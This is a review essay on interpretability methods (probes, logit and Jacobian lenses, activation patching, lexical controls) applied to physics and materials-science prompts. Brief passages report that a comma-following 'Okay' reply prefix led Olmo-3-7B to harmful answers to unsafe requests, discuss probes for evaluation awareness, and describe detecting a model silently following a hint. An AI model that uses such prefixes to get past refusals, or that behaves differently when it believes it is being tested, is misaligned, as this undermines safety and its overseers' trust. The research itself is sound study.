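The association doesn't depend on what the word means. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for that stage and retrained the model. When replies started with "Chicken", accuracy was 37.2% in the retrained model, up from 2.4% in the model trained on the unedited data. Starting with "Okay" gave 38.3% in the retrained model.

To see what the cues did internally, Wang and colleagues took each layer-24 state from the replies, found the ten most similar states from training documents, and recorded what kinds of document these came from. "Okay" shifted the reply states towards reasoning texts. The opening "Problem" shifted them towards a separate group of texts about how to reason, but accuracy with this opening was only 6.3%. In one example, the model restated the task and listed steps but never calculated the answer.

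The position of the cue also mattered. Without a cue, accuracy was 38%. Adding "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised it to between 69% and 71% and caused a lasting shift towards reasoning texts. Adding it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs caused the same shift at first, but the shift soon faded, and accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%.

Openings that strongly shift a model's states towards reasoning texts can still lead to very different behaviour. Two versions of "Okay" both moved Olmo-3-7B's states towards reasoning texts. When the model received unsafe requests, "Okay" after a full stop and a blank line led to harmful replies 0.2% of the time, while "Okay" followed by a comma did so 42.4% of the time.

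A physics study could run into this problem if its textbook prompts ended with "Let's calculate" and its everyday prompts didn't. The textbook states might then cluster because they resemble the start of a worked solution. The size of the effect would depend on the model, since none of the cues Wang and colleagues tried were effective for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Words and numbers in materials science

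How well a model's written reply reflects its internal states also seems to depend on the type of answer. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 25 models on four tasks. In two, the models answered in words, naming a compound's crystal system and completing facts about materials. In the other two, they answered with numbers, giving a material's band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can conduct) and its dielectric constant (a measure of the material's response to an electric field).

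On the word tasks, the models were usually wrong and gave different answers when asked the same question ten times. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) made them more accurate and more consistent. On the number tasks, they were often consistently wrong. Fine-tuning reduced their errors, but it made some models more consistent and others less consistent.

Fine-tuning on one numerical property, band gap or dielectric constant, often improved predictions of the other. After fine-tuning on band gaps, GPT-4.1's typical error on dielectric constants fell from 16 to 7.9. Training on tasks with word answers rarely helped with tasks with number answers, or vice versa. Venugopal and colleagues conclude that the type of output determines a model's behaviour, but they never asked for the same property in both forms. Crystal system and band gap differ in physics as well as in answer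 type. Asking for the band gap both as a number and as a category, such as metal or insulator, would separate the two explanations.

The researchers also trained probes to predict each property from the last-token states of three fine-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. In all three models, probes on intermediate layers predicted band gaps at least as accurately as the written answers did. This is evidence that a last-token state can hold more information than the next token requires. However, the probes were trained on about 31,000 labelled compounds, so some of their accuracy may come from learning how composition relates to band gap during that training.

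The dielectric constant gave the opposite result, with a typical probe error of 6 to 7 compared with about 2.3 for the written answers. Most of the gap came from materials with unusually high values. For materials close to the average, the probe error was 0.9 to 1.6 times that of the written answer, depending on the model. Intermediate states therefore don't always give a more accurate value than the written answer, even for the same model and type of answer.

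### Controls for scaffolding and answer format

Researchers can use several controls to separate these effects from the physics:

| Control | Use with the rails | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No answer options | Ask what happens without listing possible replies | Replies that begin with the same word |
| Shuffled and counterbalanced options | Use each letter and position equally often for each mechanism | Effects of the multiple-choice format |
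| States read before the question | Record the state at the end of the description | Effects of any text before the description |
| Templates crossed with mechanisms | Put both rails in every template | Words tied to one mechanism, such as "clamped" |
| Scaffold with the physics removed | Replace the description with neutral text | Effects that need both template and physics |

Leaving out the answer options removes the shared letters, but the remaining similarity between states may still not come from the physics. The 72 Gemma prompts in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* had no options, yet numerical comparison still explained their grouping. The same project also copied states between answer formats, which tests whether a decision signal transfers, not just whether the states are similar.

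If a study needs answer options, shuffling them randomly may not be enough. With ten two-option questions about a mechanism, there is an 11% chance that at least eight correct answers share the same letter. Counterbalancing prevents this by using each order equally often. In the rail example, averaging the states over both orders gives the free and clamped rails the same format part and the same mixture of "A" and "B". The subtraction that removed vocabulary earlier would then remove these too.

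Reading the states before the question is the most complete way to exclude the answer format. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the states over the description are identical whether the question after it requires a letter, a number or free text. Because this match is guaranteed, it can't be used to tell whether the model represents the physics in the same way across formats when it answers.

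A state taken before the question may also miss physics that the model works out only after reading it. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that states over a model's generated text reflected the content of a prompt better than states over the prompt itself. Comparing the states for different descriptions both before the question and just before the answer would show whether they become more similar between those points.

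*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows why each kind of content should be tested in each template. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish test questions, which had a rigid format, from ordinary user requests, which were conversational. When a language model rewrote ordinary requests in the test format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

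Devbunova then trained a second probe on both kinds of content in both formats, and the error on the rewritten requests fell sharply to 7.2%. But because its training included all four combinations, this probe may have learned to recognise four sources of text without learning what makes something a test. A stricter experiment for the rails would train a probe on several templates and test it on one left out of training.

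The last control measures how well a probe can predict the mechanism from the scaffold alone. Researchers can replace each physical description with neutral text of similar length, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and test a probe trained on the original prompts. If the probe still predicts the mechanism more often than chance, the scaffold contains information about it. Neutral text is safer than a blank space because a model may represent a prompt with missing content in an unusual way.

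## How technical vocabulary can stand in for physics

Researchers can hold templates and answer options constant, but technical terms are harder to control because they are part of the physical description. Texts about metal lengthening as it warms often contain the phrase "thermal expansion", and texts about other processes rarely do, so a probe that had learned only the phrase would usually identify the process correctly.

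Vocabulary would still mislead such a probe. It can treat different processes as equivalent because their descriptions share a term. It can also miss the equivalence between two descriptions, such as the textbook sentence and the platform remark, when one lacks the term, even though the model has the relevant knowledge.

### A test that crosses mechanism and wording

The crossed design from the four-rail example can detect both errors. It helps to choose mechanisms with the same outcome, so that the states can't differ just because the model expects a different answer. For example, warming a rail lengthens it by αLΔT, and pulling on it lengthens it by FL/(AE), where F is the force, A is the rail's cross-sectional area and E is a measure of the steel's stiffness.

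| Wording | Warming | Pulling |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "The rail undergoes thermal expansion" | "The rail undergoes elastic elongation" |
| Everyday | "The track grows a little as the day gets hotter" | "The track grows a little as the winch pulls harder" |
| Foils | "Gaps allow for thermal expansion. The rail lengthens as its temperature rises at constant tension" | "Gaps allow for thermal expansion. The rail lengthens as its tension rises at constant temperature" |

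The foils test whether a classifier relies on the term. Both contain exactly the same words, but temperature and tension have swapped roles. A bag-of-words classifier receives only word counts, so it can't tell the foils apart or score above 50% on such pairs. A probe that had learned the phrase "thermal expansion" from the technical sentences would label both foils as warming and also score 50%. The everyday sentences don't contain the phrase, so there it could only guess. A probe that had learned the mechanism should label all six sentences correctly.

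Word counts are too weak a baseline for the everyday sentences. A word-counting program treats "hotter" and "thermal" as unrelated, but a model's embeddings for them, the lists of numbers it starts with before any layer processes the sentence, are probably similar. A stricter baseline averages these embeddings. A claimed physical signal should beat both baselines, because even a simple word-based classifier can beat chance, as one did in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. Similarly, reading a mechanism's name out of a model's internal state, as in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, is stronger evidence that the model represents the physics if the name isn't in the text.

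The everyday sentence about the winch doesn't specify that the track would spring back, so it loses some content, as the plain account of the elastic collision did. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports a similar loss of precision when generic paraphrases replace terms such as "NP-hard".

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) varied both the framing of patients' questions and whether they used technical or plain language. Framing generally affected the models' answers in the same direction in both styles. The study did not examine the models' internal states.

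### A signal for jargon itself

A model's states may carry a signal for technical wording, whatever the topic. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned on medical text whether particular terms in hospital notes were jargon. They calculated how much each model component, such as an attention head, contributed directly to the answer. Some of the components that helped identify medical jargon also helped with jargon from materials science.

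If that result holds for physics, "undergoes thermal expansion" and "undergoes elastic elongation" would share something that the platform remark lacks. The evidence is modest, because the general model was right 58.8% of the time and the medical model 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 367 of the 368 questions that only the medical model got wrong, it labelled an ordinary term as jargon. The clinical vocabulary around the term may have been enough to make it look specialised.

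### What happens when familiar names disappear

The most detailed study of a missing-word effect inside language models concerns causal questions rather than physics. It builds on a test from *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), which replaced variable names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. On questions about the effects of interventions, this lowered the accuracy of five small models by 7.6 percentage points on average. Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points. The small models lost almost nothing on questions whose variables already had invented names. They lost the most on topics where people have strong everyday beliefs, including 21.3 points on questions about vaccines.

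Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, then asked what kind of failure this is. If q is the original question and T(q) the version with placeholders, the lexical gap is

Δ = average of [1(answer to q is right) − 1(answer to T(q) is right)]

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A gap of 0.08 means that accuracy is 8 points higher with the original names.

One question concerns a husband who has a 77% chance of setting an alarm. The alarm has a 76% chance of ringing if he sets it and a 26% chance if he doesn't. The task is to determine whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The probability of ringing is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26, or 64.5%, so the answer is no. In the placeholder version, the husband becomes X₂ and the alarm becomes X₃, but the numbers, the question and the answer stay the same.

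Yu considers two explanations for the gap. The placeholder version may lack necessary information, or the model's states may still contain that information but the model may not read it out in the same way, which Yu calls representational misalignment. To distinguish these explanations, Yu retrained the models until the gap closed and examined what had changed inside them. If retraining worked by suppressing the story, the story should become harder to recover from the placeholder states. If it corrected a misaligned read-out, the story should remain recoverable or become easier to recover.

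The retraining adjusted a small add-on module and left the model's own weights alone. It used 1,500 questions from a causal benchmark called CLadder, each in both versions. It rewarded correct answers to both and penalised differences between the answer probabilities. Accuracy on 200 new questions changed as follows:

| Model | Original, before | Placeholders, before | Original, after | Placeholders, after |
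|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 54.5% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 58.0% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.5% | 58.5% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Training on both versions accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on the original questions alone widened the gap from 8.0 to 9.5 points, while training on both versions without the penalty reduced it to 1.0. On 1,000 questions, however, the four Qwen and Llama models had gaps of only 1.0 to 2.2 points before retraining, and none was clearly different from zero. Their accuracy was also barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

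### What the probe and patching results show

Yu trained a probe on the last-token states for the original questions to recognise which of 12 groups of variable names a question used, then tested it on the placeholder versions. After retraining, the probe's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 59.0% to 68.0% in the 14B model and from 58.5% to 70.5% in the 32B model. This is evidence against the idea that retraining closed the gap by erasing the story.

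This result is weaker evidence that the placeholder states already contained what the model needed. The alarm question still includes words such as "ringing" and "silent", so a model could recognise the story from those. The model also doesn't need the story for the calculation, which is the same whoever owns the alarm.

The cosine similarity between the two versions' last-token states also increased, from 0.963 to 0.995 in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging over all tokens would have hidden most of this increase, reducing it from 0.032 to 0.006. But high similarity didn't guarantee consistent answers. Phi-3-mini had the highest similarity of the four models measured before retraining, at 0.990, yet its accuracy was 4.5 points lower with placeholders.

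Yu used activation patching to test whether the last-token state affects the answer, copying this state from the original question into the run with placeholders about 80% of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-7B before retraining, accuracy on the placeholder questions rose from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% for the originals. The patched answer matched the original answer on 97% of questions, compared with 68.5% when the copied state came from a random question. In the 14B model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.5%, and the answers matched on 99.5% of questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answers matched on at least 98% of questions, but accuracy hardly changed because the placeholders had barely lowered it.

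A further control suggests that the patch mainly transferred "yes" or "no". When the copied state came from a different question with the same predicted answer, the match was still 96.5%, and accuracy was 62.0%. The experiment therefore shows that this late state controls the answer, but gives little evidence that the state carries the causal structure of a particular question. The experiment also doesn't test whether the placeholder state had the missing information, because the copied state came from the original version.

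Yu also looked for a single correction that would work for every question. Subtracting a constant vocabulary part, as in the idealised rail example, made no difference to the gap, and more flexible linear maps often widened it. One of them increased Qwen2.5-7B's gap on CLadder from 8.0 to 13.5 points. The best correction Yu tried, linear or nonlinear, still left a gap of 5.0 points. At least on these causal questions, changing the words doesn't seem to shift every state in the same way.

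### Where the retraining failed

Phi-3-mini's gap closed mainly because its accuracy on the original questions fell, and its states hardly changed. Gemma-2-2B became more accurate on both versions, but its intermediate layers differed more on the answer than before. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed in all three training runs, whereas Qwen2.5-3B succeeded in all three. Size wasn't the only factor, since Phi-3-mini is larger than Qwen2.5-3B but didn't succeed. Mistral-7B became very accurate on CLadder, but its score on a school mathematics test fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. A gentler training recipe avoided most of that drop but left its CLadder accuracy close to 60%.

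The invariance also depended partly on the placeholders used in training. With VAR_A and VAR_B instead of X₁ and X₂, the retrained Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 14.5 points, up from 8.5 before retraining.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions, retraining reduced the gap from 35.0 to 23.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.4 to 16.8 in the 14B model. On e-CARE, a test of everyday causal judgement, the same models improved by only 2.0 and 0.8 points, and the 32B model's gap grew.

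The accuracy gaps on these two benchmarks are hard to interpret because the program replaced every noun. "What happens when a stone hits a window?" would become "What happens when X₁ hits X₂?", which also fits a ball hitting a wall. The two questions are not strictly equivalent, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the missing information. Yu's explanation in terms of misaligned states is most convincing for CLadder, where the numbers in the question determine the answer.

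Yu warns that a closed gap "cannot by itself prove deeper causal understanding". Applying the method to physics would also need care. In the rail question, "steel" determines the coefficient α, so a version that replaced "steel" with the placeholder X₁ would have to supply α to describe the same physics.

### Invented words with definitions

*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) avoided much of this problem by defining the replacement words. The study used 500 puzzles about family relationships, each in two versions. One version might state that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is Eric's parent, then ask how Julia is related to Eric. The other would define "wug" as the sibling relation and "nuk" as the parent relation and present the same facts as wug(Julia, Ben) and nuk(Ben, Eric), so the answer to both is "aunt".

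When they answered without visible reasoning, all four models did better with familiar words than with invented ones. The gap was 35.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 26.6 for Gemma 4 26B, 12.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 5.4 for Qwen3.8-Max. Most of Qwen3.8-Max's gap came from questions about great-aunts and great-uncles. Vocabulary may not explain the whole gap, because the versions with invented words were longer and sometimes gave the facts in a different order.

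In a follow-up with harder puzzles, Pashby changed how two of the models had to answer. They named the relation freely, chose it from a printed list of the 15 permitted relations, or replied with a letter that stood for one of them.

| Model | Answer format | Familiar words | Invented words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Free | 92.0% | 56.4% | 35.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Printed list | 95.6% | 91.6% | 4.0 points |
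| Gemma 4 31B | Letter | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Free | 61.2% | 49.6% | 11.6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Printed list | 78.8% | 88.6% | −9.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Letter | 87.2% | 89.0% | −1.8 points |

The list almost closed Gemma's gap but reversed Qwen's. Accuracy with invented words rose by 35 points for Gemma and 39 for Qwen, but Qwen had started with a much smaller gap. Qwen also gained 17.6 points with familiar words. Part of its gain may come from learning which relations were permitted, since in the main experiment it often gave others, such as "sister".

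These models could therefore solve many more of the puzzles with invented words than their free answers suggested. Extra reasoning had a similar effect. When Pashby allowed up to 512 tokens of it on the original puzzles, each of the three locally run models' scores on the two versions differed by no more than about a point. Comparing internal states might mislead in the same way as the free answers, because a failure to connect "wug" with "sibling" could look like a failure to represent the relation. Pashby didn't measure internal states, but the weights of three of the models are available for such a test.

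### Physics questions in plainer words

*From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of changed terminology in physics. The researchers gave 33 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate thermodynamics to OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten times per version. The model answered 52% correctly in the original wording, 53% after moderate changes to the technical terms and 49% after severe ones. Each score has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so only the severe changes may have had an effect, and it was small. Making the sentences less clear lowered accuracy more, to 40% for moderate changes and 43% for severe ones.

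The instructions given with the questions affected accuracy more than the terminology did. Across 17 prompts, accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, with an uncertainty of about 3 points. Simple instructions did about as well as several elaborate ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Prompts that told the model to eliminate wrong options did poorly.

The small effect of terminology doesn't show that GPT-4o would cope equally well with fully everyday descriptions. In a question about an ideal gas, both altered versions kept the symbols ΔU = 0 and ΔH = 0, meaning no change in internal energy or enthalpy, so most of the technical content remained. The severe version also changed the physics by replacing a fall in total Gibbs energy, which indicates whether a process can happen spontaneously, with a negative energy change "for everything". Taken literally, that violates conservation of energy.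 The 3-point drop may therefore partly reflect faulty questions.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of three worlds in everyday language, with no modern physics terms. One world follows Aristotle's account of motion. Another obeys F = mv, so doubling the force on an object doubles its speed instead of its acceleration. The third, "Decay World", has invented laws in four areas of physics. The models had to infer rules from 10 to 12 observations, state them precisely and predict outcomes in new situations. They passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World.

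In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they reverted to ordinary physics. Everyday descriptions were apparently enough to prompt the models to use those laws, even where they didn't apply. A strong model therefore doesn't necessarily need technical terms to use its knowledge of physics. But the test had no matching version in technical language, and it changed the laws as well as the wording, so it can't measure the effect of vocabulary.

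### When relying on a term is reasonable

Experts also rely on technical terms. The physicist in the 1981 card-sorting research looked for the word "smooth" to choose a method. Pashby suggests that familiar words have greater "semantic valence", meaning they have many learned connections to other words and inferences, which a one-sentence definition can't recreate. A model that uses these connections is using part of its knowledge.

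Someone who struggles to explain an idea without its technical term may still understand it. In *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (2025), students had to explain a potential energy curve in terms a second grader could understand. One student reported knowing many of the concepts but finding them hard to simplify, while another blamed a poor grasp of the subject. A model that fails on an everyday description could have either problem.

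Relying on a technical term causes errors only when the term's usual association doesn't match the physics. For example, liquid water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C. Physicists describe this with a negative coefficient of thermal expansion, so a correct text can use the term "thermal expansion" for something that is getting smaller. A model that treats the term as meaning "gets bigger when heated" would be right about steel but wrong about water in this range. An overall score can hide such errors. If a test contains 95 ordinary texts and 5 foils like the water example, a probe that relies entirely on the term can still score 95%, so researchers need to report the score on the foils separately.

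## Single states and changes of state: experiments on materials mechanisms

The term "thermal expansion" can correctly describe shrinking as well as growth, so a good test of the physics has to track the direction of the change as well as the topic. *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (Markus Buehler, July 2026) reports the most direct test. Buehler studied Gemma-4-E4B-it in four ways: reading words out of single states, checking which states lie close together, measuring how a state changes when the physical input reverses, and altering states to see whether the answers change too.

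### Reading words out of single states

Buehler translated states into words with a direct read-out, which works like the logit lens, and with the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens that same month in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They designed it to correct a weakness of the logit lens, which reads every layer as if it stored concepts in the same way as the last layer.

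Suppose that a state has only two numbers, and that the output matrix O computes the score for "expansion" from the first. If an early layer stores the concept in the second number, the state (0, 1) contains it, but the logit lens gives "expansion" a score of 0. This happens because the lens applies O directly to the early state, skipping the later layers that would move the second number into the first position.

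The Jacobian lens estimates such moves from small changes. Nudging one number in the state at layer ℓ and position t slightly changes the final states at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the table of these changes per unit of nudge. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

They apply this average to a state before using the output matrix:

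lens(h) = softmax(O · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step. In the two-number example, J swaps the numbers, so (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and "expansion" scores 1. If J leaves every state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. J is averaged over many contexts because a Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how that prompt uses a concept. The average keeps what the state tends to make the model say across those contexts, now or later.

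The lens can pick up concepts that appear nowhere in the text. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. If the lens also showed "expansion" on the platform remark about the metal track, the model would at least have connected the remark with the right topic.

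Buehler applied both read-outs to 50 held-out materials descriptions. Three independently fitted Jacobian lenses reproduced the ranking of concepts. Word sets from both read-outs, apparently with the target terms removed, were enough to identify 9 of 10 mechanism families blind. Someone guessing independently among ten families each time would get at least nine right about 9 times in a billion.

Agreement between the three lenses is weaker evidence than the blind identification, because all three could share an error. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes one possible error. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, part of each token's final score doesn't depend on the state, and that part had a correlation of 0.66 with how common the token is. A lens could therefore produce consistent rankings by favouring commas and other filler. This error wouldn't explain the blind identification,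 because filler wouldn't distinguish ten families of mechanisms.

In the same replication, the Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, also reports replicating several of the main experiments on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B. The dispute matters little for Buehler's result, because the word sets from the direct read-out also worked.

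### What the words leave open

The words could come from ordinary association. A description of a crack growing under load might bring up "fracture", "stress" and "failure" in any model trained on enough engineering text, and removing the name of the mechanism would leave the other words. Researchers could test this by giving the same blind identifier the words whose embeddings are closest to those of the words in the description. If the identifier also recognized nine families from that list, the later layers would have added nothing that the test could detect.

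A reader's comment on the review shows why such a baseline is useful. The reader used a Jacobian lens to detect when a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance.

Some of the words the lens shows may also be guesses about how the text will continue. Yan, Ding and colleagues (*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, 2026) found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average Jacobian. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one just after it, and others involve a few positions with unusually wide influence. At the end of a sentence about a hot rail, the lens might therefore show "expand" because that word is likely to come soon. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest influence made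 the lens better at finding correct intermediate concepts.

Yan and colleagues also showed that the average Jacobian is exactly the best linear prediction of the final states if the states have a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Real states aren't quite Gaussian, and the rest of the network isn't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both grew with distance from the last layer, which helps explain why the lens gives poor results in early layers.

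If a mechanism word is missing from the top lens words, the model may still be using the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, the model used this property and supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top lens words. When the model was asked to name the part of speech that came next, words related to "adjective" appeared among them at three positions in the same passage.

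The standard lens also has no entry for "thermal expansion", because it scores one token at a time. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the direction for a token w as

d(w) = Jᵀ Γᵀ u_w

where u_w is the token's row in the output matrix, written as a column, and Γ contains the learned scaling factors from the final rescaling step. A token's rank depends on the dot product of d(w) with the state. "Thermal" and "expansion" therefore get separate scores, and both could be high for a text about a heating company that is opening new branches.

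The averaging creates another difficulty for physical laws. Warming a rail should favour "longer", while warming pure silicon should favour "lower" for its electrical resistance. These opposite effects of "warmer" could partly cancel when averaged over both contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which analyses the lens in simplified systems, measures how much the dynamics change between states or periods using a quantity called context coherence. Relations that reverse between materials would be hard for any method that averages over contexts, so the lens is probably better at identifying a topic than at showing which way a quantity will change.

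### Neighbourhoods that numbers could explain

Buehler next used 72 prompts without answer options to test whether states for the same mechanism lie close together. They did, forming neighbourhoods specific to each mechanism. But an exact audit of the graph of links between states showed that numerical comparison explained this organisation equally well.

The two explanations can predict the same grouping. Suppose ten prompts compare how far two rails lengthen, and ten compare the friction on two blocks. Every rail prompt happens to give the larger number second, and every friction prompt gives it first. States that recorded only the position of the larger number would then form two groups that exactly match the two mechanisms.

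Mixing the number order within each mechanism would show whether the states are grouped by physics or by number order. If each mechanism had five prompts in each order, states grouped by physics would still have only neighbours with the same mechanism. If the states were grouped by number order, each prompt would have nine others in its group, but only four would share its mechanism, so about 44% of its neighbours would match.

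The audit shows only that this arrangement of prompts can't separate the mechanisms from the numbers; Gemma's states may still contain information about mechanisms. Without the audit, the 72 prompts would have looked like good evidence that the model organises materials science by its physics.

### What subtraction cancels and what it leaves

For the third part, Buehler compared prompts that were identical except for the direction of the physical input, and measured how the model's state changed from one to the other. As in the example with four rails, subtracting one state from the other removes the effect of the template and most of the vocabulary.

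The table below is illustrative. It assumes that each state is a list of four numbers, one each for the template, the vocabulary, the direction of the input and the direction of the response, and that these numbers don't affect one another.

| Subject | Heated | Cooled | Heated minus cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a steel rail (direct law) | (10, 3, 1, 1) | (10, 3, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
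| Mass of a steel rail (neutral) | (10, 2, 1, 0) | (10, 2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| Resistance of pure silicon (inverse law) | (10, −3, 1, −1) | (10, −3, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 2, −2) |

The states for the heated and cooled rail have a cosine similarity of 0.96, even though the rail lengthens in one and shortens in the other. Nearly all of that similarity comes from the shared template and vocabulary, and subtracting one state from the other removes both. The last number in the difference is 2 for the direct law, 0 for the neutral law and −2 for the inverse law.

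The third number doesn't cancel, because the two prompts differ in that respect. It might represent heat, or just a general sense of "more" and "less" that the model would also use for prices or populations. It appears in all three differences, so even a state change for the rail's mass, which warming doesn't affect, would look large.

Neutral laws can help remove this general signal. Subtracting the neutral change from the other two leaves (0, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, −2), which point in opposite directions. Before this subtraction, the cosine between the changes for the direct and inverse laws was 0, which hid their opposite responses.

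Only the direction of the response remains, and it may not be specific to any physical mechanism. "The rail gets longer" and "the price goes up" could produce the same fourth number. That number might also represent the word the model is about to write. Asking whether the rail gets shorter would help distinguish the direction of the response from the upcoming word, because the answer for a heated rail would change from "yes" to "no" while the physical response stayed the same.

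Real states may not separate this cleanly. A model could represent "heated" differently in a sentence about silicon than in one about steel, and subtraction would not remove that difference. Researchers can at least check the set-up by subtracting the states at a token before the first changed word, where the result should be zero.

Gurnee and colleagues used a related subtraction to isolate concepts. They recorded Claude's state just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts in the same template. A few Jacobian-lens directions could express only 6% to 7% of the variance in the resulting vectors. But when the researchers used the part expressed by these directions to replace the item represented in the model's state, the new item reached the top five candidates on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remaining part scaled to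 the same size. A component that barely affects the overall similarity of two states can therefore have a large effect on the answer.

### Thirty-nine laws out of forty

Buehler tested 60 "frozen" relations, presumably meaning the list was final before testing began. The state changes ordered direct, neutral and inverse laws as the physics required, and were correctly oriented for 39 of the 40 laws with a direction. Lexical controls were near chance.

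Coin-flipping would almost never produce such a score. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences of 40 flips. One of them has no mistakes and 40 have exactly one, so

P(39 or more correct) = 41 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 4 in 100 billion. This treats every law as a separate flip, but laws about related materials or processes may share words and physics, and so succeed or fail together. If the 40 laws behaved like ten independent groups, the chance of getting every group right would be 1 in 1,024. With five groups it would be 1 in 32. The result is still impressive, but its strength depends on how different the laws really are.

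Even the smallest of these figures would rule out only chance as an explanation. A systematic cause, such as a signal for the expected answer, could produce 39 correct orientations without any knowledge of materials.

The near-chance lexical controls exclude some of these causes but not all. Suppose each prompt contains an input word, "raise" or "lower", and a law word, "grows" or "shrinks". The outcome goes up for "raise" with "grows" and for "lower" with "shrinks", and down for the other two combinations. A simple word-based control adds up a score for each word, and a positive total means "up". It would therefore need

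raise + grows > 0 and lower + shrinks > 0

raise + shrinks < 0 and lower + grows < 0

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of all four scores must be positive, but adding the last two shows that it must be negative. No set of scores can meet all four conditions, so a control of this kind can't sort all four combinations correctly, however informative the words are.

Gemma's states did better, so the model must have combined the input with the law in some way, which is more than counting words. But the combination could be as simple as multiplying signs, where two negatives make a positive, and a model could do that without any information about what the quantities are.

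### Whether the prompt supplied the law

What the results for the 39 laws show about physics depends heavily on whether the prompts stated the laws. Buehler checked whether the state's movement "followed the supplied constitutive law". A constitutive law describes how a material responds to something acting on it, as when a rod stretches under a load. "Supplied" most naturally means that the prompt contained the law, but it could also mean that Buehler used the law only in scoring, as the standard for a correct orientation.

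If the prompt stated that a material's resistance falls as its temperature rises and then described a rise in temperature, the model would only have to apply the stated rule. The result would usefully show that the conclusion is visible in the state change, but the same procedure would work for an invented quantity. If the prompt named only the material and the change in temperature, the model would have to recall the law from its training.

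Four kinds of prompt would separate these possibilities:

| Prompt | Expected change if the model follows the prompt | Expected change if the model recalls physics |
|---|---|---|
| A heated steel rail, with the correct law | Longer | Longer |
| A heated steel rail, with the law reversed | Shorter | Longer |
| A heated steel rail, with no law | No consistent direction | Longer |
| An invented quantity, with a made-up law | As the law requires | No consistent direction |

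Any of the four prompts except the one with the correct law can distinguish the two explanations. Buehler calls the set of laws a counterfactual benchmark, perhaps because some of the laws differ from the real ones, though "counterfactual" could equally refer to the reversed inputs.

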